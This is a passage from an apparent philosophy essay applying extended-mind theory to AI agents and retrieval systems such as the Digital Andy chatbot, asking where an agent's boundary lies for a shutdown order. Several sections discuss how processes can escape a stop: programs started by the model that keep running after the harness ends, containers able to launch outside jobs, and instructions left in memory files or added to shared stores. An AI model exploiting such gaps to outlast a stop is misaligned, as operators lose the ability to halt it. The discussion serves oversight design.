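Adams and Aizawa can take the status of a person's brain for granted and argue only about the pencil, but the status of an AI agent's model is itself disputed. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask what kind of thing a language model is, and in particular whether it is an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, assess language models against several philosophical theories of representation, including those based on information, causation and structure, and argue that the models satisfy key ones.

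The words that go into and come out of a model have conventional meanings. The patterns of numbers inside it are harder to classify, because training produced them and nobody assigned them meanings by agreement. The model did learn from text that people had already given meaning, but this does not by itself make the content of those patterns derived if Adams and Aizawa are right to reject a similar argument about people. Clark had suggested that a mental image of overlapping circles, used to reason about sets, gets its meaning from a convention about diagrams. Adams and Aizawa reply that nobody would picture a car if cars had never been invented, but this fact about the image's history doesn't make its content conventional.

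They could still exclude the model because of how it processes information. In 2010 they said that brains could process language, unlike the electronic devices on their list, because brains process information differently. Language models have since acquired this ability, though perhaps by very different means from brains. I do not expect the proposed mark to settle the matter soon.

Neither result would give a sensible shutdown boundary. If the model has the mark and ordinary tools lack it, only the model is cognitive, so the boundary would leave out the harness, the memory file and any running programs. If the model lacks it too, the agent has no cognition, so a stop order based on the mark would cover nothing.

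Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike calling a language model cognitive can call it a computational system instead, and call its use of outside resources an extended computational process. Readers could then describe the multiplication without first deciding whether the model thinks. But almost everything in the travel agent's environment computes, including the airline's booking system, so the new terms don't settle where the extended process ends.

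### Parts of a mind, or tools that a mind uses

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the joke about the pencil with another joke. He asks why a neuron in a monkey's visual area V4 thought there was a spiral in front of it, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. This is absurd because it treats a part as if it could think alone. Neither a neuron nor a pencil can think alone, but that doesn't prevent either from being part of something that thinks. Similarly, if every thinking system had to be capable of consciousness, it would not follow that each of its parts had to be conscious.

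Clark says that he and Chalmers used coupling to explain when an object becomes part of a larger cognitive system, not to argue that coupling makes the object itself cognitive. He adds that Adams and Aizawa need coupling too, because a mark of the cognitive could show at most that something is suitable to be part of a mind, not whose mind it belongs to.

He also questions whether every part of the process needs non-derived content. When Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes states of his brain, which have such content even if the ink does not. One could say the same of the multiplication. If the model's internal states have non-derived content, the process from the question to the final answer contains some, even though the interpreter's part contains none.

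This is a good reply to the charge of a simple fallacy, but it does not show that the interpreter belongs to the agent. Clark agrees that not every kind of coupling is enough. He separates incorporation from mere use by the conditions of easy access, reliability and trust, which were designed for something like a notebook. An interpreter that runs for a fraction of a second, and only for some sums, is at best an unclear case.

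Rupert's hypothesis of embedded cognition holds that thinking depends on outside props without including them. This gives a simpler description, in which the model uses the interpreter but the interpreter is not part of the model's thinking. The hypothesis also explains why tools are worth having, because an interpreter is useful to a language model largely for how differently it works. It follows exact rules, whereas the model produces likely text and can make mistakes in long calculations. Some defenders of extended minds think such differences support their view, because inner and outer parts complement each other. Wheeler answers that we should expect these differences if the outside part only supported a mind that remained inside.

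Wheeler nevertheless thinks that minds may extend if science supplies a suitable mark of the cognitive. He mentions one possible mark, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's older proposal that intelligence comes from a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that combines and rearranges symbols according to their structure. On a restricted version of this view, a neural network and the written symbols it manipulates could form one such system, and all of it would be cognitive. A language model that writes and reads Python code looks rather similar. Wheeler uses the proposal, without claiming that it is true, to answer Clark's worry that scientists will base any mark on brains and so favour what is inside the head.

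The choice of a mark of the cognitive could therefore reverse the result for the interpreter. A requirement of non-derived content excludes it, but the interpreter is an almost perfect example of a machine that manipulates symbols by rule, so under Newell and Simon's proposal it might have a stronger claim to be included than the model does.

### Whether a stop order can depend on the dispute

None of these philosophers was writing about shutdown, so applying their arguments to it is a further step. Two engineers might have to stop the travel agent while it is doing sums. One thinks the interpreter is part of the agent's mind, and the other thinks the agent merely uses it. They have the same logs and the same list of running programs, and both expect that if they disable the interpreter, the model will either try the sum unaided or report that it can't do it. They disagree about how to classify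 the interpreter, and nothing they could observe on the laptop would settle it.

Adams and Aizawa recognise that the debate could become a quarrel over the word "cognitive". They reply that brains contain a distinctive natural kind of process, which science can investigate. So the dispute may well be about something real in psychology, and Rupert's evidence on human memory bears on it. But an operator with a few minutes to stop an agent can't wait for a theory of cognition, and a boundary that depended on one would fail the requirement that other people can check it.

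A stop order can avoid the question of whether the interpreter belongs to the AI system by referring to causes and effects. It could require that the harness stop calling the model and the interpreter, and that no program started at the model's request still be running. An engineer can check both. *Tool usage*, a tutorial on giving language models access to Python functions, describes a setting that displays what happens during tool calls and another that requires a person to approve each call. With controls like these, an operator can block the interpreter whether or not it counts as part of the system.

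The distinction might matter more after the agent has stopped, when people ask which component was at fault. Suppose the interpreter has a faulty currency library, so the agent adds up the fares wrongly and buys the more expensive ticket. The log would show correct code and a wrong result, which is enough to trace the fault to the library. But if a contract made the operator responsible for errors "by the AI system", the parties might argue about whether the error was the system's or that of a tool it used. The extended-mind thesis would support counting the interpreter as part of the system. A better contract would list the components it covered.

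Whether the interpreter counts as part of the AI system could also affect what people preserve. Investigators should keep the code, the output and the interpreter version in any case, because they may need to repeat the calculation. But suppose a company wants to preserve a model for its own sake and keeps only the weights. If the interpreter was part of what did the thinking, the company would have kept only part of the thinker. On the embedded view, it would have lost a tool. Losing an ordinary interpreter would matter little, since a fresh copy of the same version does the same work, but a store of unique records would be harder to replace.

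### When the program keeps running

The interpreter in the example exits as soon as it prints the number. If a stop order arrives a second later, the calculation has left only text on the laptop. But the model could use the same tool to start a program that looks up a fare every minute and writes it to a file. The harness might receive a short message that the program had started, and the model might never read the file.

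In Clark's later wording of the parity principle, an outside process is part of the cognitive process "for that time", meaning while it does the relevant work. The multiplication could therefore be part of the agent's thinking for only a few milliseconds. A boundary that moved this quickly would be useless to someone deciding what to switch off. The operator has to find and stop the fare program, as with the nightly script, whether or not it counts as part of the agent's thinking.

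Some interpreters are intermediate cases because they stay open between calls and keep earlier results in memory. The model could multiply the numbers now and use the product ten minutes later. The session does no work while it waits, but it holds information and can run new code immediately. An operator could close it, first saving its contents if investigators might need them.

Stopping the harness may not stop the programs it started. On many operating systems, a program can keep running after the one that launched it ends, and closing the connection to a remote server may leave code running there. Engineers can prepare for this by setting a time limit on each call and running the interpreter in a container, an isolated environment whose programs they can end together. The container should not have permission to start or schedule programs outside itself, because ending the container would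 not stop them.

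## Digital Andy, a chatbot with a borrowed library

The travel agent's code interpreter runs only after the model outputs a request for it. In many chatbots, by contrast, an ordinary program looks up information before the model runs and sends it to the model with the user's question. Smart and colleagues built such a chatbot, Digital Andy, to answer questions about the philosophy of Andy Clark, one of the three authors. They asked whether it counted as an extended system, and found that they first had to decide which part of it was the thinker.

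### Building the library

Other philosophers had already made a chatbot of Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3 on his writings, which means training the model further so that its weights change. Smart and colleagues did not change their model's weights. They collected 58 publications with Clark as first author, including seven books, and removed the notes, figures and reference lists, which left about 980,000 words.

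They cut this text into chunks in two ways, producing 7,931 paragraphs averaging 156 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and 1,086 sections averaging 1,146 tokens. An OpenAI embedding model then converted each chunk into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers. Chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Supabase hosts the database that holds the chunks and their vectors, and OpenAI hosts the language model, a version of GPT-3.5. A desktop app connects the database and the language model, so the app is Digital Andy's harness.

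### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks about Clark's cat, Lolo, with the app set to search paragraphs. Retrieval-augmented generation then works as follows:

1. The app sends the question to the embedding model, which returns a vector.
2. The database measures how far this vector is from the vectors of the stored paragraphs. For a question *q* and a chunk *c*, the squared distance is (*q*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *c*₂)² and so on, up to the 1,536th number.
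3. The database returns the 20 closest paragraphs. If the app were set to search sections, it would return five.
4. The app builds a prompt from an instruction to use the retrieved information, the 20 paragraphs and the user's question. It adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to impersonate Clark.
5. The app sends all this to GPT-3.5, which outputs an answer.
6. The app displays the answer.

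At average length, 20 paragraphs come to about 3,100 tokens, or 0.25% of the library. The model receives nothing else from the library for that question, so its answer depends heavily on the search. When Smart and colleagues asked about Lolo, the closest paragraph mentioned the cat by name, and Digital Andy answered correctly. When they searched by section instead, none of the retrieved sections mentioned Lolo, and the answer was wrong. The vector for a long section reflects its general subject, so a passing remark about a cat barely affects it.

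### Twenty questions in four conditions

Smart and colleagues wrote 20 questions about Clark's work and asked the same model each question under four conditions. The table shows the results for one of these questions and for the further question about the cat.

| Retrieval | System prompt | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct |
| Sections | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Wrong |
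| Off | Be a helpful assistant | Discussed the Germanic origins of the name | Wrong |
| Off | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Wrong |

The good answers in the last condition surprised the researchers. With retrieval off and the ordinary prompt, the model replied that it was not familiar with "wideware", one of Clark's terms. With retrieval still off but a different system prompt, it explained the term correctly. GPT-3.5 had probably learned about Clark's work in training, and the new prompt led it to use what it had learned. A model's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that its weights lack the information. To find out what a store adds, researchers have to compare the model's answers with the store to the best answers it can give without it.

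Smart and colleagues ran each of the 20 questions once per condition and judged the quality of the responses informally themselves. They thought the answers were better overall with retrieval than with the changed prompt alone, but the test was too small to establish by how much.

### The redundancy problem

Otto needs his notebook because his brain does not hold the museum's address. GPT-3.5, however, apparently already had much of Clark's philosophy in its parametric memory, which makes the comparison with Otto less exact. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

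They give the same answer for multiplication with pen and paper. Inga could look up the museum's address in a notebook even though she remembers it, and the notebook would still count as part of her mind if its entry guided her walk. So it doesn't matter if the store repeats information already in the weights, as long as the model uses what it receives from the store.

They have some evidence that GPT-3.5 did. Its answers occasionally mentioned "retrieved information", despite an instruction in the prompt not to. They also asked it about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle about why a brain that tries to avoid surprises doesn't seek out a dark, empty room. Its answer mentioned predictive processing, the theory of the brain that gives rise to the puzzle, only when retrieval was on.

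Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. To credit retrieval with a correct answer, researchers must show that the model could not have answered correctly without the passage and that the passage changed the answer. A citation is not enough, since a model can cite a source for something it would have written anyway. Judging from single runs, the paragraph about Lolo meets this standard, but the passages about Otto do not. However, Tang and colleagues want to measure how much retrieval improves a system, while the extended-mind thesis needs only the second condition, that the passage changed the answer. Inga's notebook would meet that condition if a wrong entry sent her to the wrong street, even if she could have remembered the right one without it.

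Redundancy matters more for shutdown than for the philosophy. If Clark withdrew permission to use his work and the operator deleted the database, Digital Andy could no longer answer questions about the cat, but it could still explain Otto. If the operator cut off GPT-3.5 instead, the database would still hold nearly a million words of Clark's text, which another model could use.

### The agency problem

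Smart and colleagues found it harder to dismiss the problem that GPT-3.5 does not start the retrieval. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, whereas GPT-3.5 does nothing until the app has finished the search and sent it a prompt. The app takes the question, searches the database, calls the model and displays the result. One could therefore describe the model as an extension of the app just as easily as the reverse.

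They compare this with a case where a man called George looks things up for Otto. If George acts on Otto's requests, or watches Otto and anticipates what he will need, Otto could still be the one with the beliefs. The app isn't much like George, because it sends requests to the model and never receives any from it. Smart and colleagues also put the case to Digital Andy, which answered that someone else's retrieval could still be part of an extended mind. This answer is weak evidence, since the chatbot draws on the same literature as its builders.

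They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system. A footnote adds that the three authors do not all agree on how important the agency problem is, and that the view in the paper is Smart's.

Smart's reason for excluding the database, the model's passivity, seems weak. None of the four conditions that Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's case concerns what starts the retrieval, and automatic delivery makes a store more reliable. People also remember many things without trying to, as when a smell brings back a childhood kitchen. Smart could reply that the smell sets off a process in the person's own brain, whereas Digital Andy's search happens outside the model, but the parity principle treats location as irrelevant. It is harder to explain why the model should count as the centre of the system at all, when the app has at least as good a claim.

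### Models that request their own searches

Smart and colleagues think newer systems escape the agency problem because the model controls the retrieval. Their first example is active retrieval, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In the main version, the model drafts its next sentence without looking anything up. A program then checks the probability the model gave each token in the draft. If any probability is below a set threshold, the program searches for relevant documents and the model writes the sentence again with the results in its input.

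Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and the model drafts a sentence in which Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, with a probability of only 0.2 for "Pennsylvania". The program searches, and the model can correct the sentence to the University of Delaware. Searching with the mistaken sentence might return misleading pages, so Jiang and colleagues also tried removing the doubtful words or turning them into a question.

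This helps with redundancy, because the program searches only when the model's output suggests that it lacks the information. It is a doubtful answer to the agency problem, because a person chose the threshold and a program outside the model applies it. At a threshold of 0 the program never searches, and at 1 it searches for every sentence. Tang and colleagues therefore class the method as a loop that its designers fixed in advance. They call retrieval agentic only if the model itself determines, while running, whether to search, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop.

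Jiang and colleagues also tested a version closer to this, in which the model writes a search command with its own query and a program pauses to run the search. They found that these queries might be unreliable, because the researchers could prompt the model but not train it further. Developers have since trained models for the task. Tang and colleagues describe Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to alternate between reasoning and searching. This training puts the tendency to consult the store in the model's weights.

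In the kind of agent that *Agentic-R* (2026) studies, the model writes out what information is still missing, outputs a query, receives passages and repeats these steps until it outputs an answer. Coding agents often work directly on files. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, let the model run commands such as grep, which finds exact strings of text. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared these harnesses with a custom one on the same collection of text and found that how well a search method worked varied with the harness.

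The harness has a large role even when the model requests the searches. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a cycle of tool requests and results like the travel agent's. But before the first call, Codex's harness has already inserted the user's stored instructions and a description of the computer. Like Digital Andy's passages, these reach the model without its requesting them. *Harness-1* (2026) divides the work differently. The model chooses what to search for, keep and verify, while the harness maintains the lists of candidate documents and evidence.

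The agency problem doesn't seem to return just because the harness calls the model first and can refuse its requests. A friend's remark about an exhibition set off Otto's search, and a locked drawer could have prevented it, but neither makes Otto part of something else. Smart and colleagues are probably right that the problem disappears for searches the model requests. The likeness to Otto is still incomplete, because he wrote his notebook himself. In the systems Tang and colleagues examined, the agent could choose what to retrieve but could not change what the store contained.

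### Three cores, three boundaries

The parity principle leaves the choice of core open, though for people the usual choice is the biological one. In an interview that the blogger Downes quotes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows. Digital Andy has no usual core. Smart and colleagues first use the name for the model together with the retrieved passages, and later, in the argument about agency, for the model alone.

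The table applies Smart's requirement that the core start the exchange with a resource and use what comes back. The last row is an online service that describes uploaded pictures in words, and the app then uses the description as a search query.

| Part | Model as core | App as core | Whole loop as core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Core | Extension | Core |
| App | Outside | Core | Core |
| Vector database | Outside | Extension | Core |
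| Embedding model | Outside | Extension | Core |
| Picture service | Outside | Extension when in use | Extension when in use |

If the model is the core, the boundary contains only the model. Only OpenAI could stop it, and doing so would cut off OpenAI's other customers while leaving the app and the library intact. Someone who rejected Smart's requirement could add the database, because its passages reach the model with every question, and perhaps the app that delivers them. So choosing the core doesn't settle the boundary, which also depends on whether one accepts Smart's requirement, and the three authors disagree about that.

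If the app is the core, the extended system includes almost everything. The app queries the database and the model for every question and displays the answer without checking it, which at least resembles reliable access and automatic endorsement. But the extension includes a model that the user has no right to switch off. It is also strange to call the app a thinker, since it mostly passes text between services.

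Engineers do sometimes treat the harness as the core. Bolin calls the Codex harness "our agent", and users can connect it to a different model service. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) argues that the harness determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. This is a good reason to put the harness inside the boundary, but a weaker reason to make it the core, because it could not produce an answer without a model.

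The remaining option is to start with the whole loop of app, database and model as the core. Clark might prefer this. In a profile on Dropbox's blog, he rejects the idea that a mind starts out internal and gains technology later, and describes brains as organs for creating extended systems from the beginning. But someone would have to decide how far the loop reaches before applying the parity principle, so the principle wouldn't be the reason those three parts are in the core. It could only help decide whether further services belong, such as the one that describes pictures.

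These differences had practical consequences when OpenAI retired the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 that Smart and colleagues had tested, and by November the page no longer listed it among upcoming retirements. If the model is Digital Andy's core, the tested version ended with the shutdown, but if the app is the core, Digital Andy lost only a replaceable part. Smart and colleagues report that the app works just as well with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the library needs no changes when the model is replaced. Those two models are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, after which a user would need another model. A chatbot that depends on fine-tuning can't switch models this way, because OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with its base model.

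OpenAI uses "shutdown" narrowly to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard developer API. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated machines to keep using the model. A stop order that used this definition could let the same model keep answering requests from the same app.

Smart's requirement also gives an awkward result for the travel agent. Its model outputs the queries to the vector database, but the harness sends the memory file automatically. If the model is the core, the database is therefore inside the boundary and the file is outside. Yet the file matters more at shutdown, since it is more likely to contain a leftover instruction. A developer could bring the file inside by having the model output a query for it, without changing the file's contents. A company that wanted to keep a database off the list of things to stop could have the harness search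 it automatically.

If a stop order has to name a core, the program that starts each exchange is probably the most convenient choice, because an engineer can identify it from logs and it often runs on the operator's own machine. This reason is practical and has no basis in the parity principle. An operator could also stop Digital Andy without naming a core, by closing the app, revoking its access to OpenAI and Supabase, and checking that no more requests arrive. The operator would have to do the same for the public version that Smart and colleagues put online, which would keep answering questions after the desktop app closed.

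## The same database inside the program and across a network

Digital Andy's app searches its library over the internet, because the library is on Supabase's servers. A developer could load the library into the app instead. At four bytes per number, the vectors for all 7,931 paragraphs would take about 49 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. The app would find the same paragraphs for each question, but faster. In *Memory in the Loop*, Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi argue that this difference in speed helps decide whether a store is part of an agent's memory or a database the agent consults.

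### Accessibility as a time budget

Clark and Chalmers required information to be directly available without difficulty, but they set no time limit. Khan and Lipizzi set one by counting a store as available in the right way if using it takes little time compared with a reasoning step. A reasoning step is one call to the language model and typically lasts about a second.

In a test, searching an in-process store, which runs inside the same program as the harness, took about 0.085 milliseconds. The figure given for a round trip to a cloud database was 110 milliseconds. A search by meaning must also wait for an embedding model, which took about 0.032 milliseconds for a small model on the same computer and about 202 milliseconds for an online service.

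Their formula gives the number of lookups an agent can afford in each step. Let *r* be the time the model spends reasoning in one step, *c* the time for one lookup (embedding plus search), and *f* the number of lookups per step. Let β be the largest share of the total time that the designer will allow for memory. A step with *f* lookups takes *r* + *fc* in total, and *fc* of that goes on memory, so the designer's limit requires

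*fc* ≤ β(*r* + *fc*).

Collecting the terms in *f* gives *fc*(1 − β) ≤ β*r*, and dividing by *c*(1 − β) gives the largest affordable number:

*f*ₘₐₓ = (β / (1 − β)) · (*r* / *c*).

If memory may take a tenth of the total time, β / (1 − β) is one-ninth, so a one-second step allows about 111 milliseconds for lookups. With an in-process store and a local embedding model, a lookup takes 0.1166 milliseconds, so the agent can make about 953 per step. With a cloud store and an online embedding service, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds, which allows 0.36 per step, or roughly one every three steps. An in-process store with an online embedding service allows only 0.55 per step. Moving the database into the program therefore achieves little if every query must still go to another company's server.

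Khan and Lipizzi think that a fast enough store is eligible to be working memory, the small amount of information that a thinker keeps ready for the task at hand. It is working memory only if the agent also regularly consults it and acts on it, which depends on how the developer has connected it. They use "working memory" for a function in the agent's design, and concede that the store has none of the mechanisms of human working memory. They also accept that measuring speed could not settle the dispute over coupling and constitution, so their claim is conditional on functionalism.

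Clark and Chalmers imagined something similar for people. They suggested that in the distant future, someone who needed extra short-term memory might plug a module into their brain, and that processes using the module would be just as cognitive as if it had always been there.

### Changing only the delay

To test whether speed affects what an agent does, Khan and Lipizzi gave a model 24 security alerts in four batches of six. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts. The model could see only its last four exchanges, so it lost track of earlier work. For each alert, it chose whether to investigate or skip it as a duplicate. Whenever it chose to investigate, ordinary code called a loop guard searched the store for a matching investigation and blocked any repeat.

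The guard's searches could take at most 100 milliseconds per batch. When too little time remained for another search, the investigation went ahead unchecked. The researchers then added a delay to each search and changed nothing else. The delay did not change the answers returned by the searches that ran.

| Added delay per search | Searches that fitted the budget | Duplicates investigated, out of 12 |
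|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five sets of alerts, and the ranges cover two models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The difference between no delay and 110 milliseconds is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 252 ways to split ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them give a difference this large, so the probability is 2/252, or 0.0079.

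The result is less surprising than the table might suggest, since a guard limited to 100 milliseconds can't complete a search that takes 110. Khan and Lipizzi also ran a version with a scripted agent and no language model, which they present as an illustration of this arithmetic, and they rest their case on the runs with real models. But the budget rule explains much of the pattern in those runs too. The runs with real models also show that the models miss about seven in 12 duplicates without help. Khan and Lipizzi disclose that Khan develops the in-process store used in the experiments.

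Designers choose the budget, so the researchers tried larger ones with GPT-5 nano. Even with 500 milliseconds per batch, an average of 1.6 duplicates still got through with a 110-millisecond delay.

They also tested a common alternative to the guard, in which the harness copies the store's contents into the model's input once, at the start of each batch. The models then investigated only 0.4 to 0.6 duplicates on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fast guard. The few repeats were consistent with the copy's inability to include alerts that arrive during the batch. By the paper's standard, a store that the agent reads once per batch is outside its reasoning loop, but on this task it affected the agent's actions almost as much as a store inside the loop.

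### A fast store that the agent read once

In another experiment, a user planned a trip with an agent over six turns. The user mentioned five lasting constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the agent to list them. The model received only the last four messages, which by then no longer included the constraints. Khan and Lipizzi ran the test five times with each of four models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5.

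Without memory tools, the four models recalled none of the five constraints in any run, even when the instructions warned them that earlier messages would disappear. With tools to save and recall information, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five. A model couldn't see what it had already saved, so it often saved the same constraint again in different words, up to four times. The store kept everything, but a search returned only eight entries, and the copies crowded out other constraints.

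The researchers then added a check that skipped a save if the store already held a very similar entry. The averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and 18 of the 20 runs were perfect.

An instruction to restate every constraint at the end of each reply did at least as well without a store, scoring five out of five in every run. It still worked over 25 turns, but it cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory, compared with 0% to 26% more for the store with the check. The conversation can hold the same facts as the store, so deleting the store when stopping an agent may not remove them.

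Searches in the trip store took about 0.165 milliseconds, well within the time budget, but Khan and Lipizzi decline to call the store extended working memory. The agent read it only once per run, when the user asked for the list, and had planned the whole trip without consulting it, so the store failed the reliability condition. The duplicate check queried the store before every save but did not affect when the agent read from it.

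The loop guard's store was a better candidate because the guard searched it before every investigation and always acted on the result. An engineer could confirm this by reading the code, whereas most claims about what a model relies on are harder to check. But the guard is part of the harness and can work without the model having any information about it. The example therefore works best if the core includes the harness. If the core is the model alone, the guard that consults the store and accepts its results is outside the core.

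### Moving the boundary without changing the store

One could turn Khan and Lipizzi's criterion into a shutdown boundary by counting a store as part of an agent if the harness queries it at every step and the agent's time budget for memory allows at least one lookup per step. The table shows how many lookups per step the budget allows for four arrangements of the travel agent's vector database, with memory limited to a tenth of the total time. The one-second figures come from Khan and Lipizzi, except the one for the cloud store with local embedding. All the other figures follow from their formula and measurements.

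| Arrangement | Half-second step | One-second step | Three-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-process store, local embedding | 476 | 953 | 2,859 |
| Cloud store, local embedding | 0.50 | 1.01 | 3.03 |
| In-process store, online embedding | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Cloud store, online embedding | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

If the user copied the database from the second firm's server to the laptop and installed a local embedding model, the figure would rise from 0.36 to 953 and the database would become part of the agent. But the employer's rule against non-refundable fares would have the same wording and rule out the same flights.

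The cloud store with local embedding is so close to the cutoff that two more milliseconds of network delay would exclude it. The agent could lose part of itself because its user moved from an office to a hotel with poor Wi-Fi.

Changing the model can also move the boundary. A model that finished each step in half a second would leave less time for lookups, so the same cloud store would fall outside the agent. All four arrangements would qualify if the model took three seconds per step. A user who switched on a longer reasoning mode might therefore bring the second firm's server inside the agent without any change to the database.

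The designer's choice of β has a similar effect. If memory could take a quarter of the time instead of a tenth, even the slowest arrangement would qualify with a one-second step. Khan and Lipizzi point out that changing β never changes the ranking of the arrangements, because it multiplies every figure by the same amount. But a stop order also requires a cut-off, and β affects which arrangements meet it.

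They expect the objection that their boundary moves with the thinker's speed, and they accept that it does. They argue that working memory has always been defined by its role relative to a thinker's cycle time, not by a fixed number of milliseconds. A person who acts deliberately about once a second and takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to retrieve something can make roughly 0.6 to 2 retrievals per step. They think this fits the psychological evidence that human working memory is limited and demands attention. They also accept that a store with a 110-millisecond retrieval time would be working memory for a slow enough thinker.

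This is a reasonable account of working memory, but the effects that a stop order has to prevent do not depend on the agent's cycle time. A booking costs the user the same whether the model took half a second or three seconds to choose it. The boundary could also move during the shutdown. If an operator slowed the agent's network connection to limit the damage, stores would stop counting as part of the agent one after another while still answering its queries.

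Khan and Lipizzi also apply the formula to Otto's notebook. Finding a page takes seconds, which is longer than a reasoning step, so one lookup per step would take up more than half of Otto's time. They therefore class the notebook as extended long-term memory, which is consistent with Clark and Chalmers's treatment of its entries as standing beliefs.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use speed to decide where an agent ends. If a notebook that takes seconds to consult can be part of Otto's mind, a cloud database that takes a tenth of a second should at least be eligible as long-term memory. Yet Khan and Lipizzi describe a networked store as an external tool. Their formula seems to separate working memory from long-term memory better than it separates an agent from its surroundings.

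Clark and Chalmers also evidently accepted that something taking 300 milliseconds could be part of thinking. Their Tetris button takes about that long to select and use, which is nearly as long as a lookup in the slowest arrangement. The comparison is loose, because the button replaces a slower mental rotation, while a lookup adds time to a step.

A boundary based on speed also tends to include the store that needs no separate shutdown instruction and leave out the one that an operator might need to lock. Khan and Lipizzi recommend in-process stores that a program creates for one task and then discards, and their software could create, fill and delete about 60,000 of them per second. Such a store vanishes when the harness stops, unless the program has saved a copy to disk. A cloud database survives, and another program with the right password can use it.

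Delay can also matter at shutdown because a save may be unfinished when the agent stops. In early runs of the trip experiment, the program waited 200 to 400 milliseconds for the online embedding service each time it saved something. Several saves made during the same turn received the same identification number and overwrote one another, which destroyed 47% of them until the researchers corrected the numbering. Stopping an agent during a slow save might similarly lose an entry, or the entry might arrive after the stop. The operator should check for unfinished saves, whether or not the store is part of the agent's memory.

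### Degrees of integration

A single measure like speed may be too narrow. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, proposes eight dimensions, all matters of degree, for describing how closely a person and a tool work together. The table applies them to software, with the travel agent in place of the person, and shows what would change if the user moved the vector database onto the laptop.

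| Dimension | What it describes | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | The direction of the exchange and the amount per second | More information per second |
| Reliability | Whether the information is there when needed | No connection needed, but a lost laptop means lost data |
| Durability | How long and how often the two work together | None |
| Trust | Whether the user takes the information to be true | Probably none |
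| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use the tool | Little or none |
| Informational transparency | How easily the user understands the contents | None |
| Individualization | How far the tool suits one particular user | None |
| Transformation | How far using the tool has changed the user's abilities or the tool itself | None |

Most of the scheme's entries stay the same, which seems right because the database's contents have not changed. The scheme also separates properties that a time budget combines. Heersmink notes that an online diary survives the theft of its owner's phone, so in one respect a distant store is more reliable than a local one. A cloud database can likewise outlast the harness, so an operator may have to deal with it after the harness has stopped.

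Trust in a store can also depend on whether it is on a network, because a network can let other people edit it. Heersmink describes an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things to it. A faster connection would only deliver the child's additions sooner. The travel agent's operator would want to know who else can edit the database, because someone could add an instruction to it after the stop.

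The scheme does not provide a boundary, and Heersmink did not intend it to. A tool that scores high on every dimension is clearly part of an extended system, and one that scores low on all of them is only an aid, but there is a large grey area in between. A tool's scores also change as people get used to it. Robert Clowes had suggested that trust and transparency were the most important dimensions for external memory. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions, because concentrating on a few would mean overlooking the rest. The scheme therefore has no weights for combining the eight scores into one total.

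This is not a drawback for many purposes. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler 2025) uses Heersmink's dimensions to describe how false beliefs can develop between a person and a chatbot, and treats shared thinking as a spectrum. A metro map that a visitor uses for a few days is lower on that spectrum than Otto's notebook. One can explain how someone came to hold a delusion partly by noting that the chatbot was personal, trusted and always available, without saying exactly where the person's mind ended.

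### Outside resources that do not resemble memory

Heersmink's scheme belongs to a movement that puts less weight on parity. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, Sutton distinguishes two waves of work on extended minds. The first relies on the parity principle, and the second on a complementarity principle, under which the outside parts of a thinking system can differ greatly from the inner parts as long as the two work well together.

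Sutton illustrates this with Evelyn Tribble's research on the theatres of Shakespeare's London. Between 1594 and 1597, the actor Edward Alleyn had to learn about 71 roles, more than 50 of them new. Actors never received the full play. They had sheets with their own parts and minimal cues, and large documents called plots, which probably hung on a wall. A plot listed entrances but not exits, and did not resemble an actor's memory of a part. Scholars had found these papers puzzlingly incomplete. Tribble argues that they worked because they held so little, and that actors got the rest from the stage, the verse and each other.

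Sutton regards Otto as a special case in which the outside resource happens to do what a brain could have done. This weakens Rupert's objection that notebooks lack the characteristic errors of human memory, since a notebook is useful partly because its entries don't change. Similarly, a vector database returns the exact wording of the employer's travel rules, whereas a model's weights blend what it learned from many texts.

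Menary, in *Cognitive Integration and the Extended Mind*, places equal emphasis on how inner and outer parts combine into a whole. Elsewhere Menary distinguishes thinking that merely depends on its surroundings from thinking that forms a single system with them. On this view, the inner and outer parts join largely through practice, meaning the shared, learned ways people use lists, diagrams or number systems. An AI agent's nearest equivalent might be a procedure in its harness, such as the loop guard's rule of searching before every investigation. If so, the guard's store is more integrated than the trip store even though both are fast, as Khan and Lipizzi also concluded.

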